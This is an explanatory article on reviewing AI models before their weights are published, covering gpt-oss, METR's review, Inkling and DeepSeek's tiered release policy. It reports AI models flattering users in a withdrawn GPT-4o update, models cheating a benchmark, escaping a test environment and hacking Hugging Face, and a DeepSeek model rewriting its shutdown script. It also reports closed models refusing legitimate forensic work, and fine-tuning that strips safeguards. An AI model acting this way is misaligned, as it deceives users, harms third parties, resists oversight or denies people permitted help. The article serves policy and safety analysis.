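# Reviewing AI models before their weights are published

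## Why publishing weights differs from launching a service

Some AI companies publish their models for anyone to download. In a pre-publication review, people outside the company examine a model while the company can still withhold it. The practice is new and mostly voluntary, and there is no agreement on how much review a release needs or who should make the final decision. Much of the disagreement arises because a company can at any time change or switch off a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but cannot do either to the copies of a published model that other people hold.

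### What people download

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, converts text into numbers, runs them through a long series of calculations, and converts the result back into text. The weights are the numbers that determine what these calculations do. Training sets the weights through small adjustments over an enormous amount of text, and they hold what the model has learned.

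Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, even though training it is expensive. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has 116.8 billion weights and took 2.1 million hours of processor time to train, or about 240 years on a single chip. The finished file takes up 60.8 gibibytes. It fits on one data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes.

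In an open-weight release, the developer puts the model's weights online for anyone to download. The press often calls this "open source", but that term implies more than published weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many developers who publish weights keep back the training data or the full code, so nobody else could rebuild the model from scratch. The missing parts matter less for risk, because the weights are enough to run the model and to change it. The alternative is hosted access, in which the model stays on the developer's servers and users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface.

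People usually change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on new data. This costs a small fraction of what the original training did. A hospital might fine-tune a general model to write medical notes, or a university might adapt one to a language that its developer neglected. The same procedure can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, or give it new harmful skills. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through small, harmless-looking changes, and the loss often didn't show up in standard tests. When developers offer fine-tuning as a hosted service, they can inspect the data and turn customers away.

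Some safeguards against harmful use are in the weights, and others surround the model on the developer's servers. The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests, such as one for help with a weapon, and can also leave dangerous material out of the training text, as OpenAI did with hazardous biology for gpt-oss. On the servers, filters check what users type and what the model answers. The developer also watches accounts for signs of misuse, asks some customers to prove who they are, and bans people who break the rules.

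Somebody who downloads a model's weights gets only the safeguards that were trained into them, and fine-tuning can undo much of that protection. A developer can publish its filters alongside the weights, which helps honest businesses, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that any user can trivially disable them. OpenAI warned businesses adopting gpt-oss that they might need to add their own safeguards to match the protection around its hosted models. Casper and colleagues also report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable safeguards, and that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

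### An update withdrawn and a model beyond recall

Within a few months in 2025, OpenAI released one model as a service and published the weights of another. Comparing the two releases shows what a developer gives up by publishing weights.

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout finished on Friday, and staff monitoring early use could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, which removed much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took around 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time,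 according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and none of them had to do anything to get the earlier model.

The update had passed its review. It did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it first liked it. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and relied on the favourable results, a decision it later called wrong. Within about three days, real use revealed what the review had missed. The damage was limited because OpenAI could act on what it learned.

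That second step was not available for gpt-oss-120b, and OpenAI knew it beforehand. In July 2025 the company postponed the release to run more safety tests. Gizmodo quoted its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." Aidan Clark, who works on research at OpenAI, also wrote, "This one can't be deprecated," using the industry's term for retiring a product (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025).

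Casper and colleagues put downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, at more than 3 million a month. If someone had found a serious fault in the model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, and Hugging Face could have taken the file down. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the second *International AI Safety Report*, think such a takedown is a significant barrier for casual users. It doesn't remove copies that people have already stored or uploaded elsewhere.

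The comparison probably understates the problem. Most ordinary users of a model that flatters them would be glad to have a better version. But if the fault is that a model can help somebody build a weapon, the people who want to build one have a strong reason to keep the old file.

### What changes for a reviewer

For a hosted model, review before launch is one check among several. The developer keeps monitoring the model after launch, and a mistake leads to some days of embarrassment and repair, or worse if the harm happens quickly. For an open-weight model, most of the later checks are missing, so the review before publication has to do nearly all of the checking.

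The clearest thing a developer loses by publishing weights is the ability to monitor how people use the model. OpenAI does not offer gpt-oss in ChatGPT or through its own programming interface. Users run it on their own machines or rent it from hosting companies, so OpenAI has no traffic to search for misuse. A hosting company may see what its own customers do, but nobody sees all the ways the model is used. Casper and colleagues add that researchers struggle even to find out how far open models have spread and what people use them for, which makes it hard to learn from one release before deciding on the next.

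Publishing weights also changes what a reviewer needs to test. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, criticises developers of recent open models for assessing them by how often the models refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are useful, but they describe the model as released, and a determined attacker will fine-tune it first. A reviewer therefore needs a worst-case test, in which testers alter the model as a capable attacker might and then measure what it can do.

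To test gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned private versions for harmful ability in biology and hacking. An internal advisory group concluded that even these versions fell short of the level the company labels "High" capability. OpenAI also assessed marginal risk by comparing the model with open models already in circulation to see how much biological capability the release would add.

### How deep outsiders can look

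A developer that announces "external review" of a model may mean quite different things by it.

Hosted testing usually requires the developer to reveal the least. Outsiders use the model on the developer's servers before the public does, set it tasks and study the answers. They may get more access than a customer would. For GPT-5, some testers had versions with fewer safeguards and others could read the model's written reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). An interface can even expose some of the values the model computes while producing an answer, without the weights leaving the developer's servers.

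*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) accepts that putting questions to a model can reveal dangerous abilities, but argues that this rarely supports high confidence in the result. Testers also often have little time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When a model's weights are going to be published, people worry most about altered versions of it, which testers can't examine unless the developer lets them fine-tune the model through the interface.

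In a methodology review, outsiders examine how the developer tested its model but do not test it themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes this work from the point of view of its members, which are large AI developers. Reviewers ask, for example, whether a test about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. Because they run no tests, they cannot catch errors that appear only when someone runs them.

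OpenAI chose a methodology review for gpt-oss, reasoning that few organisations outside the major laboratories have the equipment and skill for large worst-case tests. One of the reviewers was METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It read a draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the fine-tuning data, and transcripts from an altered version of o4-mini, another OpenAI model. It then made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR could propose only what OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

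A full-access audit gives outsiders the weights to inspect and fine-tune, so that they can run their own worst-case tests. Charnock and colleagues expect this degree of access to produce the most accurate assessments, but they also list risks ranging from tampering to theft of the weights. One argument for giving reviewers full access to an open-weight model is that everyone will have it on the day of publication, and reviewers who had less will have missed things that the public can find. However, a leak during the audit would publish the model before anyone had decided to release it.

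The Frontier Model Forum suggests that checking the developer's own work may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, with independent testing added as a model comes close to one. This is sensible, but someone has to establish how close the model is, and for open weights that means how close it is after fine-tuning.

### What a review can decide

A review can end in publication, either outright or with conditions, such as more tests or retraining the model without some hazardous material. Another possible condition is a staged release, in which the developer widens access step by step and publishes the weights last, so that early users can find problems while the developer can still act on them. These conditions have to take effect before anyone can download the weights. Licence terms are hard to enforce afterwards. Özcan and colleagues mention Meta, whose terms prohibited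 military use but whose models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes.

The developer may host the model without publishing its weights, so the public can use it while the filters and monitoring stay in place. Or it may withhold the model from the public altogether, as Google did with Flamingo, which Bengio and colleagues give as an example of a fully closed model.

A developer that hosts a model this year can still publish the weights next year, but after publishing them it cannot go back to hosting alone. That gives some reason to wait when the evidence is poor, though how strong a reason depends on what people lose by waiting.

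People can lose substantial benefits when weights are withheld. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and published weights let people who couldn't afford that build on the result. A clinic or a law firm can run a model on its own machines and keep confidential data on site. Researchers can study a model's internals without asking permission, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of R1, by the Chinese company DeepSeek, with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the best of its time. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, describes DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot as lower-priced competition for OpenAI and Anthropic, with models that customers can adapt and host themselves. The best open models trail the best closed ones by only months. Firm figures for the overall benefit are scarce. Özcan and colleagues found few studies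 of what open-weight models contribute to the economy and had to reason from older work on open-source software and open science.

People who accept all of this still disagree about who should decide, partly because they disagree about how well tests predict misuse and how much harm a delay prevents. Some want little outside review. They expect publication to bring more scrutiny than any panel could, and they doubt that most releases add much to existing dangers. Others would leave the decision with the developer, which knows its model best, and have outsiders advise it, much as METR advised OpenAI. A third group wants someone independent to decide before publication, because the developer gains from a release and other people would bear most of the harm if it were a mistake.

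## The case for publishing with little outside review

In July 2026 American technology companies published a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models (Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). Kimi K3, a Chinese open model that came close to the best American ones, prompted the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 signatories, including Amazon, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Three days later Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than a hundred companies and foundations that build open tools for computer security. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* calls on governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

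Both groups argue mainly against bans, which is narrower than opposing review. The signatories want policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and favour protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", but they don't discuss review before publication. Nvidia supports "rigorous evaluation" without specifying who should do it or when. A signatory could probably accept a short outside review.

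In *6 months to live for open models*, Lambert (2026), who writes a newsletter on open AI, objects more clearly to review itself and fears that a government "right to review" would hold open models back. Academic defenders supply much of the careful reasoning. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, where they set out the benefits of open models and the limits of those benefits, then ask how much risk the models add.

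Many of these companies have money at stake. Nvidia gains from every extra model that needs its chips, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out, while Anthropic, the best-known company not to sign, earns its revenue from closed models. But Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, also signed. There are commercial interests on both sides, so pointing to them doesn't help much in deciding who is right.

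### What people gain from open weights

The developer of a hosted model decides what it may do for every user. With open weights, other people can decide differently. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of researchers who simulated online behavior, including toxic remarks. The researchers needed a model without safety filters because most closed models would have suppressed the output. Developers also regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat experiments that relied on them. A scientist who has a model's weights can rerun an experiment years later.

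Hosted services can also disappear for reasons unrelated to safety testing. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had no practical way to enforce a nationality rule on a shared cloud service, so it switched off two models worldwide. Nobody could have switched off a downloaded model that a hospital or university was running itself. That permanence is a large part of the appeal for these users, although it worries reviewers.

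Open models also give customers more choice. The signatories of Microsoft's letter argue that competition keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". They add that an organisation can run a small, cheap model for routine work and pay for the most advanced one only when needed. Kapoor and colleagues argue that when most applications depend on one product, a single flaw affects all of them, as happened with Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws in widely used processors. They suggest that the faults in open models may be less uniform because people customise the models in many different ways.

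The same researchers doubt some of the larger economic claims. They found the benefits "largely undocumented" and note that openness may matter less than its defenders suppose if customers choose models for quality. They also do not expect open models to make the market for AI chips, in which Nvidia sells, less concentrated.

### What a review requirement could cost

A large company can assign lawyers and engineers to a government review and keep earning money from its existing products while it waits. A small company with one model may be unable to wait. Lambert predicts that reviewers would clear open models far more slowly than closed ones, partly because closed models are easier to secure and partly because their developers lobby better. Kapoor and colleagues point out that some proposed rules would make developers responsible for what others do with their models, though an open developer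 has almost no way to monitor or stop those users.

The American review process has given this complaint some support. The White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models in August 2026 and showed it to a selected group of companies. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from those conversations, and more than 25 organisations of the left and right wrote to the White House to argue that the secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories. But they asked the White House to publish the framework, which would fix the unfairness without ending review.

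Whether review favours large firms depends on which models it covers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants mandatory testing only for sufficiently capable models, and he points to industry proposals that would exempt weaker models from startups and universities. A few weeks of testing would probably not be a serious burden for a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Lambert's worry about slow reviewers still applies, because a delay of many months could ruin a company of any size, and that is a reason to set reviewers a deadline.

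A national rule also cannot reach developers in other countries. Lambert argues that if the United States blocked a model and China did not, a criminal could still easily download it. Restricting one category of model, The Next Web writes, "removes it from the people who follow the rules." Hedlin (2026) adds in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open models are already Chinese. If the United States withdrew, other countries would build on those, and American researchers would lose a way to spread better safeguards through their own models.

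Amodei accepts much of this argument. He agrees that banning American companies from using Chinese models would do nothing about bad actors, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He concludes that testing has to be global and that even the Chinese government would need to take part. Lambert also thinks only a global agreement could put a ceiling on open models, but he thinks the world is nowhere near one.

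The argument works better against a ban on foreign models than against review of domestic ones. A national review can prevent little if rivals have already matched the model a developer wants to publish. But if the model would be the first open one with a dangerous ability, the decision whether to publish it still matters, though for how long depends on how fast foreign developers catch up.

### Is public scrutiny a better review?

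Lambert and Xu, in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, apply to AI the open-source software saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." On this view, thousands of people with the weights will find more problems than any panel. METR and the outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work within days or weeks, while the public can test published weights for years and in every language. The public is also independent of the developer, who can choose a friendly panel but not who downloads the model. Kapoor and colleagues also note that, in earlier digital technologies, wider scrutiny often exposed harms that developers had missed, especially when the people examining the technology belonged to the groups it harmed.

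Publishing a model's weights does not guarantee that outsiders will examine it. Volunteers study what interests them, so a model that few people care about may get no serious examination. Some checks also need more than the weights. For example, a model may score well on a test because the questions were in its training data, and outsiders can't measure that overlap if the developer keeps the data private.

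The larger difficulty is fixing a fault after somebody finds it. Open image-generating models are the clearest case, because outsiders have documented their misuse in detail. People fine-tuned these models to make sexual images of specific, real individuals without their consent. Older software could produce such images, but a fine-tuned model made it much easier for people with no skill. By early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues could point to several incidents that clearly harmed victims. They judged that open models added considerable risk here, and that technical fixes for the models already in circulation were "hard or impossible". Many of the models run on a phone or a laptop.

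Websites could still remove the versions that people had built for this purpose, and social media companies could take down the images. A nonprofit called Stop NCII already coordinated such removals across platforms. Developers could build stronger safeguards into their next models. None of these measures affected the copies on people's own machines or images shared through encrypted channels.

Other discoveries are much easier to act on. Lambert and Xu mention engineers who train out a model's censorship or fix bugs in the software that runs it. In both examples, the people running the model have the problem and want it fixed. Open-source software works so well for the same reason, since a company installs a security patch to protect itself. Someone who misuses a model has no such reason to install a fix.

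Public scrutiny is therefore probably the better way to find faults, and it may be the better review overall for faults that users want to fix. It is a poor substitute for outside review before publication when the fault is a dangerous ability and the only good remedy would have been to withhold the weights. The choice is also less stark than the eyeballs argument suggests, because a three-week outside review before publication delays public scrutiny by only three weeks.

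### When attackers and defenders get the same model

Critics of open release often point out that publication gives attackers and defenders the weights on the same day. The signatories acknowledge "real and distinct risks", including that modified versions are hard to trace. They reply that attackers already use advanced AI and that defenders need comparably strong models.

Supporters' best example comes from July 2026, when OpenAI models trying to cheat on a benchmark escaped a test environment, exploited a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios reported that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack records, commercial closed models refused the work on security grounds. According to Nvidia, Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines, used it to examine more than 17,000 actions and contained the intrusion.

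This is good evidence that defenders benefit from a capable model that nobody else can switch off or restrict. It also supports the claim that closed models can be dangerous, since closed models carried out the attack. Lambert adds that users of the chat service Discord got into Anthropic's Mythos model during a limited private test. But Hugging Face could use GLM 5.2 because its developer had already published it. A review of a few weeks before publication would have made no difference unless the attack had happened during those weeks.

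Kapoor and colleagues offer a more general reason to expect defenders to gain more than attackers. A company that runs a computer system can see its own code and activity logs, and an attacker usually can't, so an AI tool that reads these quickly helps the company most. Researchers have used language models to improve fuzzing, in which a program receives large numbers of unusual inputs until one exposes a flaw. Google has used language models to explain what malicious software does. On this basis, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws.

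They said their judgement assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and spend money on using them, and that improvements in AI would not shift the balance much towards attack. In February 2024 they knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated such searches with open models. The Hugging Face incident involved closed models and no malicious user, but it shows how far the ability has advanced since then. The judgement needs fresh evidence before anyone relies on it for a new release.

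This view is harder to defend in biology. Amodei, in Anthropic's response to the letter, doubts that broad access necessarily favours defenders and thinks the opposite "at least as likely". A capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon using materials that are easy to get. Unlike a software patch, a vaccine would take years to produce and distribute, even if things went as well as they did in Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines.

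Kapoor and colleagues answered an earlier form of this worry by pointing out that much of the dangerous information was already on the internet, and that two studies from 2024 had found that language models did not significantly improve access to it. They also suspected that information was not the main obstacle to an attack, so controls at later stages might do more good. These points were sound for the models of early 2024 and may still hold for some models, but only new tests can establish which. Neither the industry letter nor Nvidia's announcement mentions biology. Both discuss defence almost entirely in terms of computer security, where the case for openness is strongest.

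### What the US government recommended in 2024

A 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, gives defenders of open weights some official support. An October 2023 presidential order had asked the department to weigh the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* compares three options: restricting the weights of certain models, monitoring the field while building the ability to respond, and accepting or promoting openness.

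The agency chose monitoring because it found too little evidence about marginal risk either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out for good. A ban would also have cut off the research needed to settle the question. Restrictions could drive investment and talent abroad, and the risks would remain if other countries let their developers publish. The agency still did not recommend a hands-off approach, which it thought would leave the government unable to understand new dangers or prepare for them.

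NTIA's *Recommendations* also call for the government to set criteria for which models should be tested before their weights become widely available, and to publish the test results where possible. People who cite the report against regulation tend to overlook this step. The agency reasoned that a capability may be impossible to remove from circulation once it appears in an open model, so restrictions work best before then.

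NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. The US government was supposed to use that time to gather evidence and decide what to do, but NTIA admitted in 2024 that the government could not yet monitor or respond to many of the risks. The government has since begun to build a review process. However, the UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026, according to Hedlin, that the best open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. That leaves the government months to act on each new ability, and many of the models that matter come from companies outside its control.

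### What would change these holders' minds

Kapoor and colleagues are the most specific about evidence. They want researchers studying misuse to specify the attacker and the method, establish how much risk and protection exist without open models, and then measure the risk that open models add. Researchers should also consider how defences could adapt, and state their assumptions. Six of the seven earlier studies they assessed did not fully meet this standard. They accept that good evidence of serious added risk could justify new policy, though their first example is strengthening the targets of attack. They found considerable risk from sexual images and supported action against the images and the models tailored to produce them, but did not propose holding back general-purpose models.

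They also acknowledge that their method can't settle a release decision alone. It has no way to weigh benefits against risks, and it leaves out dangers nobody has thought of yet.

Lambert and Xu concede that open models near the frontier deserve monitoring for security, but they don't say what result would lead them to support a delay. The signatories of Microsoft's letter ask for demonstrated harm. If they mean harm from the open model itself, it can only be demonstrated after the weights are published. NTIA suggested avoiding this problem by treating closed models as an early warning. If testers find that a closed model can help somebody make a weapon, governments have some months before an open model can do the same. The signatories don't say whether they would count such a test result as demonstrated harm.

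## The case for letting the developer decide, with outside advice

Several developers of open-weight models already write their own rules, test each model before publication, and bring in outsiders to run tests or comment on them. The developers then decide whether to publish. They accept that a model could be too dangerous to release, but they want to make that judgment themselves.

OpenAI worked this way with gpt-oss in 2025, when it asked outside experts to review its tests. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, gave four organisations early access to its Inkling model in 2026. DeepSeek went furthest in writing down its rules, with a policy dated December 3, 2026, on which of its models the public may download.

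### What the developer knows

A developer usually has the best information about its own model. OpenAI knew which texts it had filtered out of gpt-oss's training data. It made the altered test versions with the in-house system it uses to train its reasoning models, a system few outsiders could match. It could also compare the results with those of o3, a stronger model it had already tested. An outside authority would have had to get most of this from OpenAI.

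The developer also has more ways to respond to a bad result. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site, DeepSeek may pause a release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability. The engineers who trained a model can judge quickly which of these would work. An authority that could only approve or refuse might block a model that needed only a small repair. The developer's advantage shrinks if the authority can attach conditions to its approval.

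Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) argues that people who defend computer systems learn by working with capable models, and that what they learn goes out of date as AI advances. Thinking Machines therefore wants to widen access in steps, quickly enough for the lessons to be useful. A company can adjust those steps as evidence comes in, without waiting for an official procedure.

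Developers don't know everything that matters. OpenAI needed outside specialists to help write its questions about biological weapons, and it recruited scientists with doctorates to measure how well human experts do on its laboratory tests. But a company can hire such people, so gaps in its knowledge are more a reason to get outside advice than to let outsiders decide.

Knowing a model well does not easily justify the developer's right to decide on publication. That knowledge helps in estimating the risk, but AI companies have no special expertise in judging how much risk other people should bear in return for the benefits.

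### Advice within 14 business days

METR reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI set the terms of the advice. Each recommendation had to fit the limit of 14 business days, either improve the search for dangerous abilities or add a test, concern catastrophic risk, and need only data that OpenAI could obtain. According to METR, an earlier version of the terms had included safeguards, but the final version did not.

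The reviewers read the draft paper and the transcripts, then had an hour to question the researchers. OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b after it received the reviewers' advice. This timing was useful because METR could still change the tests, but METR never examined the model OpenAI was about to publish.

Most of METR's 17 recommendations concerned the tests. Seven were for better ways to draw out what the model could do, and six were for further evaluations. Three others were requests for information, and one was for a safeguard. METR reports that OpenAI said it had adopted nine, but METR's own table adds up to eight. OpenAI gives only a joint count for METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and an individual expert, Daniel Kang. It acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations.

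METR marked six of its recommendations as urgent, and several of them involved a test called ProtocolQA. In this test, the model reads a laboratory procedure that contains a serious error, learns how the experiment went wrong, and has to explain how to fix the procedure. o3 had already beaten the expert baseline in OpenAI's other three biology evaluations, so ProtocolQA could decide whether OpenAI applied its "High" label.

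After receiving this advice, OpenAI found that an earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated the models, fixed the problem and ran them again. It added training data that resembled the test more closely and built a new test from procedures not available online. At METR's request, it also separated cases in which a model refused to answer from cases in which it lacked the ability, and stated what resources it assumed an attacker would have. METR counts five of its six urgent recommendations as implemented and the sixth, on the criteria for "High", as partly addressed.

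OpenAI turned down three other urgent recommendations, apparently from the other reviewers. One was to give the model several attempts at every task and keep the best, but OpenAI expected little extra gain from rerunning everything that way. Another was to measure how far an open model could fill in the answers that closed models refuse to give. OpenAI replied that its closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks in its tests, so it would learn little from the comparison.

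The third was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria, because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that removing it would leave a major gap in the assessment. ProtocolQA was one of the tests on which gpt-oss-120b fell short of the experts, so keeping it supported the case for release. The decision was probably sound, since the model also fell short on the new test. Still, whoever chooses which tests count has a good deal of influence over the result.

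The terms also excluded questions that matter a great deal for open weights, including the merits of publication and what might happen if somebody had more resources than OpenAI assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and publishes the result, which somebody else then builds on. OpenAI could reasonably keep a short review narrow, but METR's participation is then evidence only about the quality of the tests, not an endorsement of the release.

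### Outsiders who test the model

Besides getting outside advice on method, OpenAI had SecureBio test gpt-oss-120b, including a version that OpenAI had fine-tuned for harm. SecureBio found that this version generally did better on biology tasks than DeepSeek's R1, the strongest open model at the time, but worse than o3. Two newer Chinese models came out during the process, and OpenAI found in its own comparisons that they were roughly level with the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI then concluded that publication was unlikely to advance what open models could do in biology. A central part of the argument for release therefore came from OpenAI's own follow-up work rather than from SecureBio's testing.

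Thinking Machines involved outsiders in a wider range of tests. It gave four organisations early access to Inkling and assigned each a different area to test. Scale AI looked for general misuse. Handshake AI studied how the model treats vulnerable people, including those at risk of suicide or eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, and for signs that the model could tell when it was being tested.

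Thinking Machines Lab also ran its own evaluations and used fine-tuning to study the worst the model could do. It concluded from all this evidence that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Unlike METR's review, these tests examined the model itself. Their value depends on whether the testers could fine-tune the model or only prompt it.

DeepSeek has commissioned outside testing too. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published an assessment of a version of DeepSeek's V4-Pro model on November 25, 2026. In one test, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them.

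DeepSeek's policy now calls for evaluations without server-side filters before any open-weight release. The result supports this approach, because people who download the weights can run the model without those filters. Such testing is more realistic than testing the hosted product, but it is a weaker check than a worst-case test because the model's trained refusals stay in place.

### Where to draw the line

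Tests can inform a decision only if somebody has decided what result would prevent publication. OpenAI's written framework includes a "High" capability level, but METR could not find out exactly what a model must do to reach it. For example, OpenAI had not published which expert baselines a model would have to beat. OpenAI told METR that it decides through "a holistic process" that considers test results, possible attacks, safeguards and other evidence.

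METR raised the matter again after OpenAI published its paper. OpenAI then said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning limits recorded in advance. METR did not learn what the thresholds were, the reasons for them, or how OpenAI had registered them. Recording a threshold before testing stops a company from changing it after seeing the results, but an outsider who can't see the threshold has to take the company's word that it did not change.

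Judgment has an advantage over a fixed formula. A single score can mislead, as the faulty version of ProtocolQA did, and a rigid rule might have labelled a model dangerous because of an error in the test. But judgment also lets the company explain away a result it doesn't like. The more discretion the company has, the more important it is that someone outside can follow its reasoning.

Thinking Machines states a principle instead of a threshold. At each step, it wants to "choose the most open option the evidence supports". The options short of publication include access through a monitored interface, fine-tuning on the company's servers, and access for defenders it has vetted. It says access should widen only when the evidence supports this, so a lack of evidence counts against publication. A model it holds back can become safe enough to publish later, as defences improve.

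The principle was fairly easy to apply to Inkling, because it was not among the most capable models. The main question was whether it would add to the risk from open models already in circulation. Thinking Machines considered a finding that it would not "important but not sufficient", and also asked whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. A model with abilities that no open model yet had would be a much harder case. Sensible people who accept the principle could still disagree about what the evidence supported.

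DeepSeek has been more specific. It approves hosting and downloading separately, so approval to offer a model on its website does not allow it to publish the weights. It assesses each model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. It then places the model in one of three tiers for each risk, as the Chinese technology journalist 程 (2026) describes in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

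A model in the lowest tier, L1, is weaker in that area than the strongest open-weight model, and DeepSeek may publish it after an ordinary assessment. An L2 model matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model in that area but remains below the leading models. In this tier, DeepSeek must analyse how close the model comes to certain "red lines", consider a staged release, and apply safeguards, preferably ones that still work after publication. DeepSeek's ethics committee must also give explicit approval.

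L3 is for models that match or exceed the leading ones in a given risk area. DeepSeek may publish their weights only if the analysis shows a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines, and it must document that margin internally. The company took its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Because DeepSeek judges each kind of risk separately, a model with middling general ability could still face the strictest rules if it were exceptionally good at hacking.

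The lower two tiers have a weakness that also affects the comparisons OpenAI and Thinking Machines made. If any developer publishes a dangerous model, the strongest open model becomes more dangerous, and other companies can then publish similar ones as L1. Each release may add little while the total risk grows. DeepSeek seems aware of this, since 程 reports that the company must record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. That record could correct the problem if DeepSeek lets it override the tier.

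### Who could have stopped a release

Only OpenAI could have stopped the release of gpt-oss. Its internal Safety Advisory Group judged the test results. METR could criticise the method but had no authority over the release. Even when OpenAI postponed publication for more safety tests, it was up to OpenAI to decide when those tests were enough.

The four organisations that tested Inkling gave Thinking Machines evidence, and the company drew its own conclusion. A developer still has a reason to listen to outside testers, because one with a serious worry can make a release embarrassing by speaking out. That reason is weaker if the tester has signed a confidentiality agreement or hopes for more work from the developer.

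Under DeepSeek's policy, an ethics committee must approve the publication of any L2 or L3 model, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The committee has at least seven members, from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and DeepSeek may invite outside experts when necessary. The policy also separates the teams that evaluate models from those that manage releases, which should make it harder for a product manager to pressure the testers.

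An internal review committee is useful. A lawyer or security engineer on the committee may notice a danger that the model team would rather ignore, and a formal vote makes it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else has checked. However, the members work for the company whose release they are judging, and some represent teams that want the model to succeed. Managers above them who disagree with a refusal can change the committee or the policy.

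It is already unclear how long the policy will last. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report, noted on December 4 that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, one day after it went up. Users' saved copies were circulating on social media. DeepSeek may have removed the document for another reason, such as to correct a mistake, so the removal does not prove that it has abandoned its rules. But DeepSeek can withdraw the rules whenever it chooses, so they do not bind it as a law or contract would.

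### What the public can check

Outsiders with enough skill and computing power can test some of the developer's conclusions, but only once the weights are out and the decision can't be reversed. An independent laboratory can give gpt-oss-120b the same published biology questions that its developer used, or fine-tune Inkling to see whether dangerous abilities emerge. It can also compare a DeepSeek model with the strongest open model of the time to judge whether L1 was the right tier.

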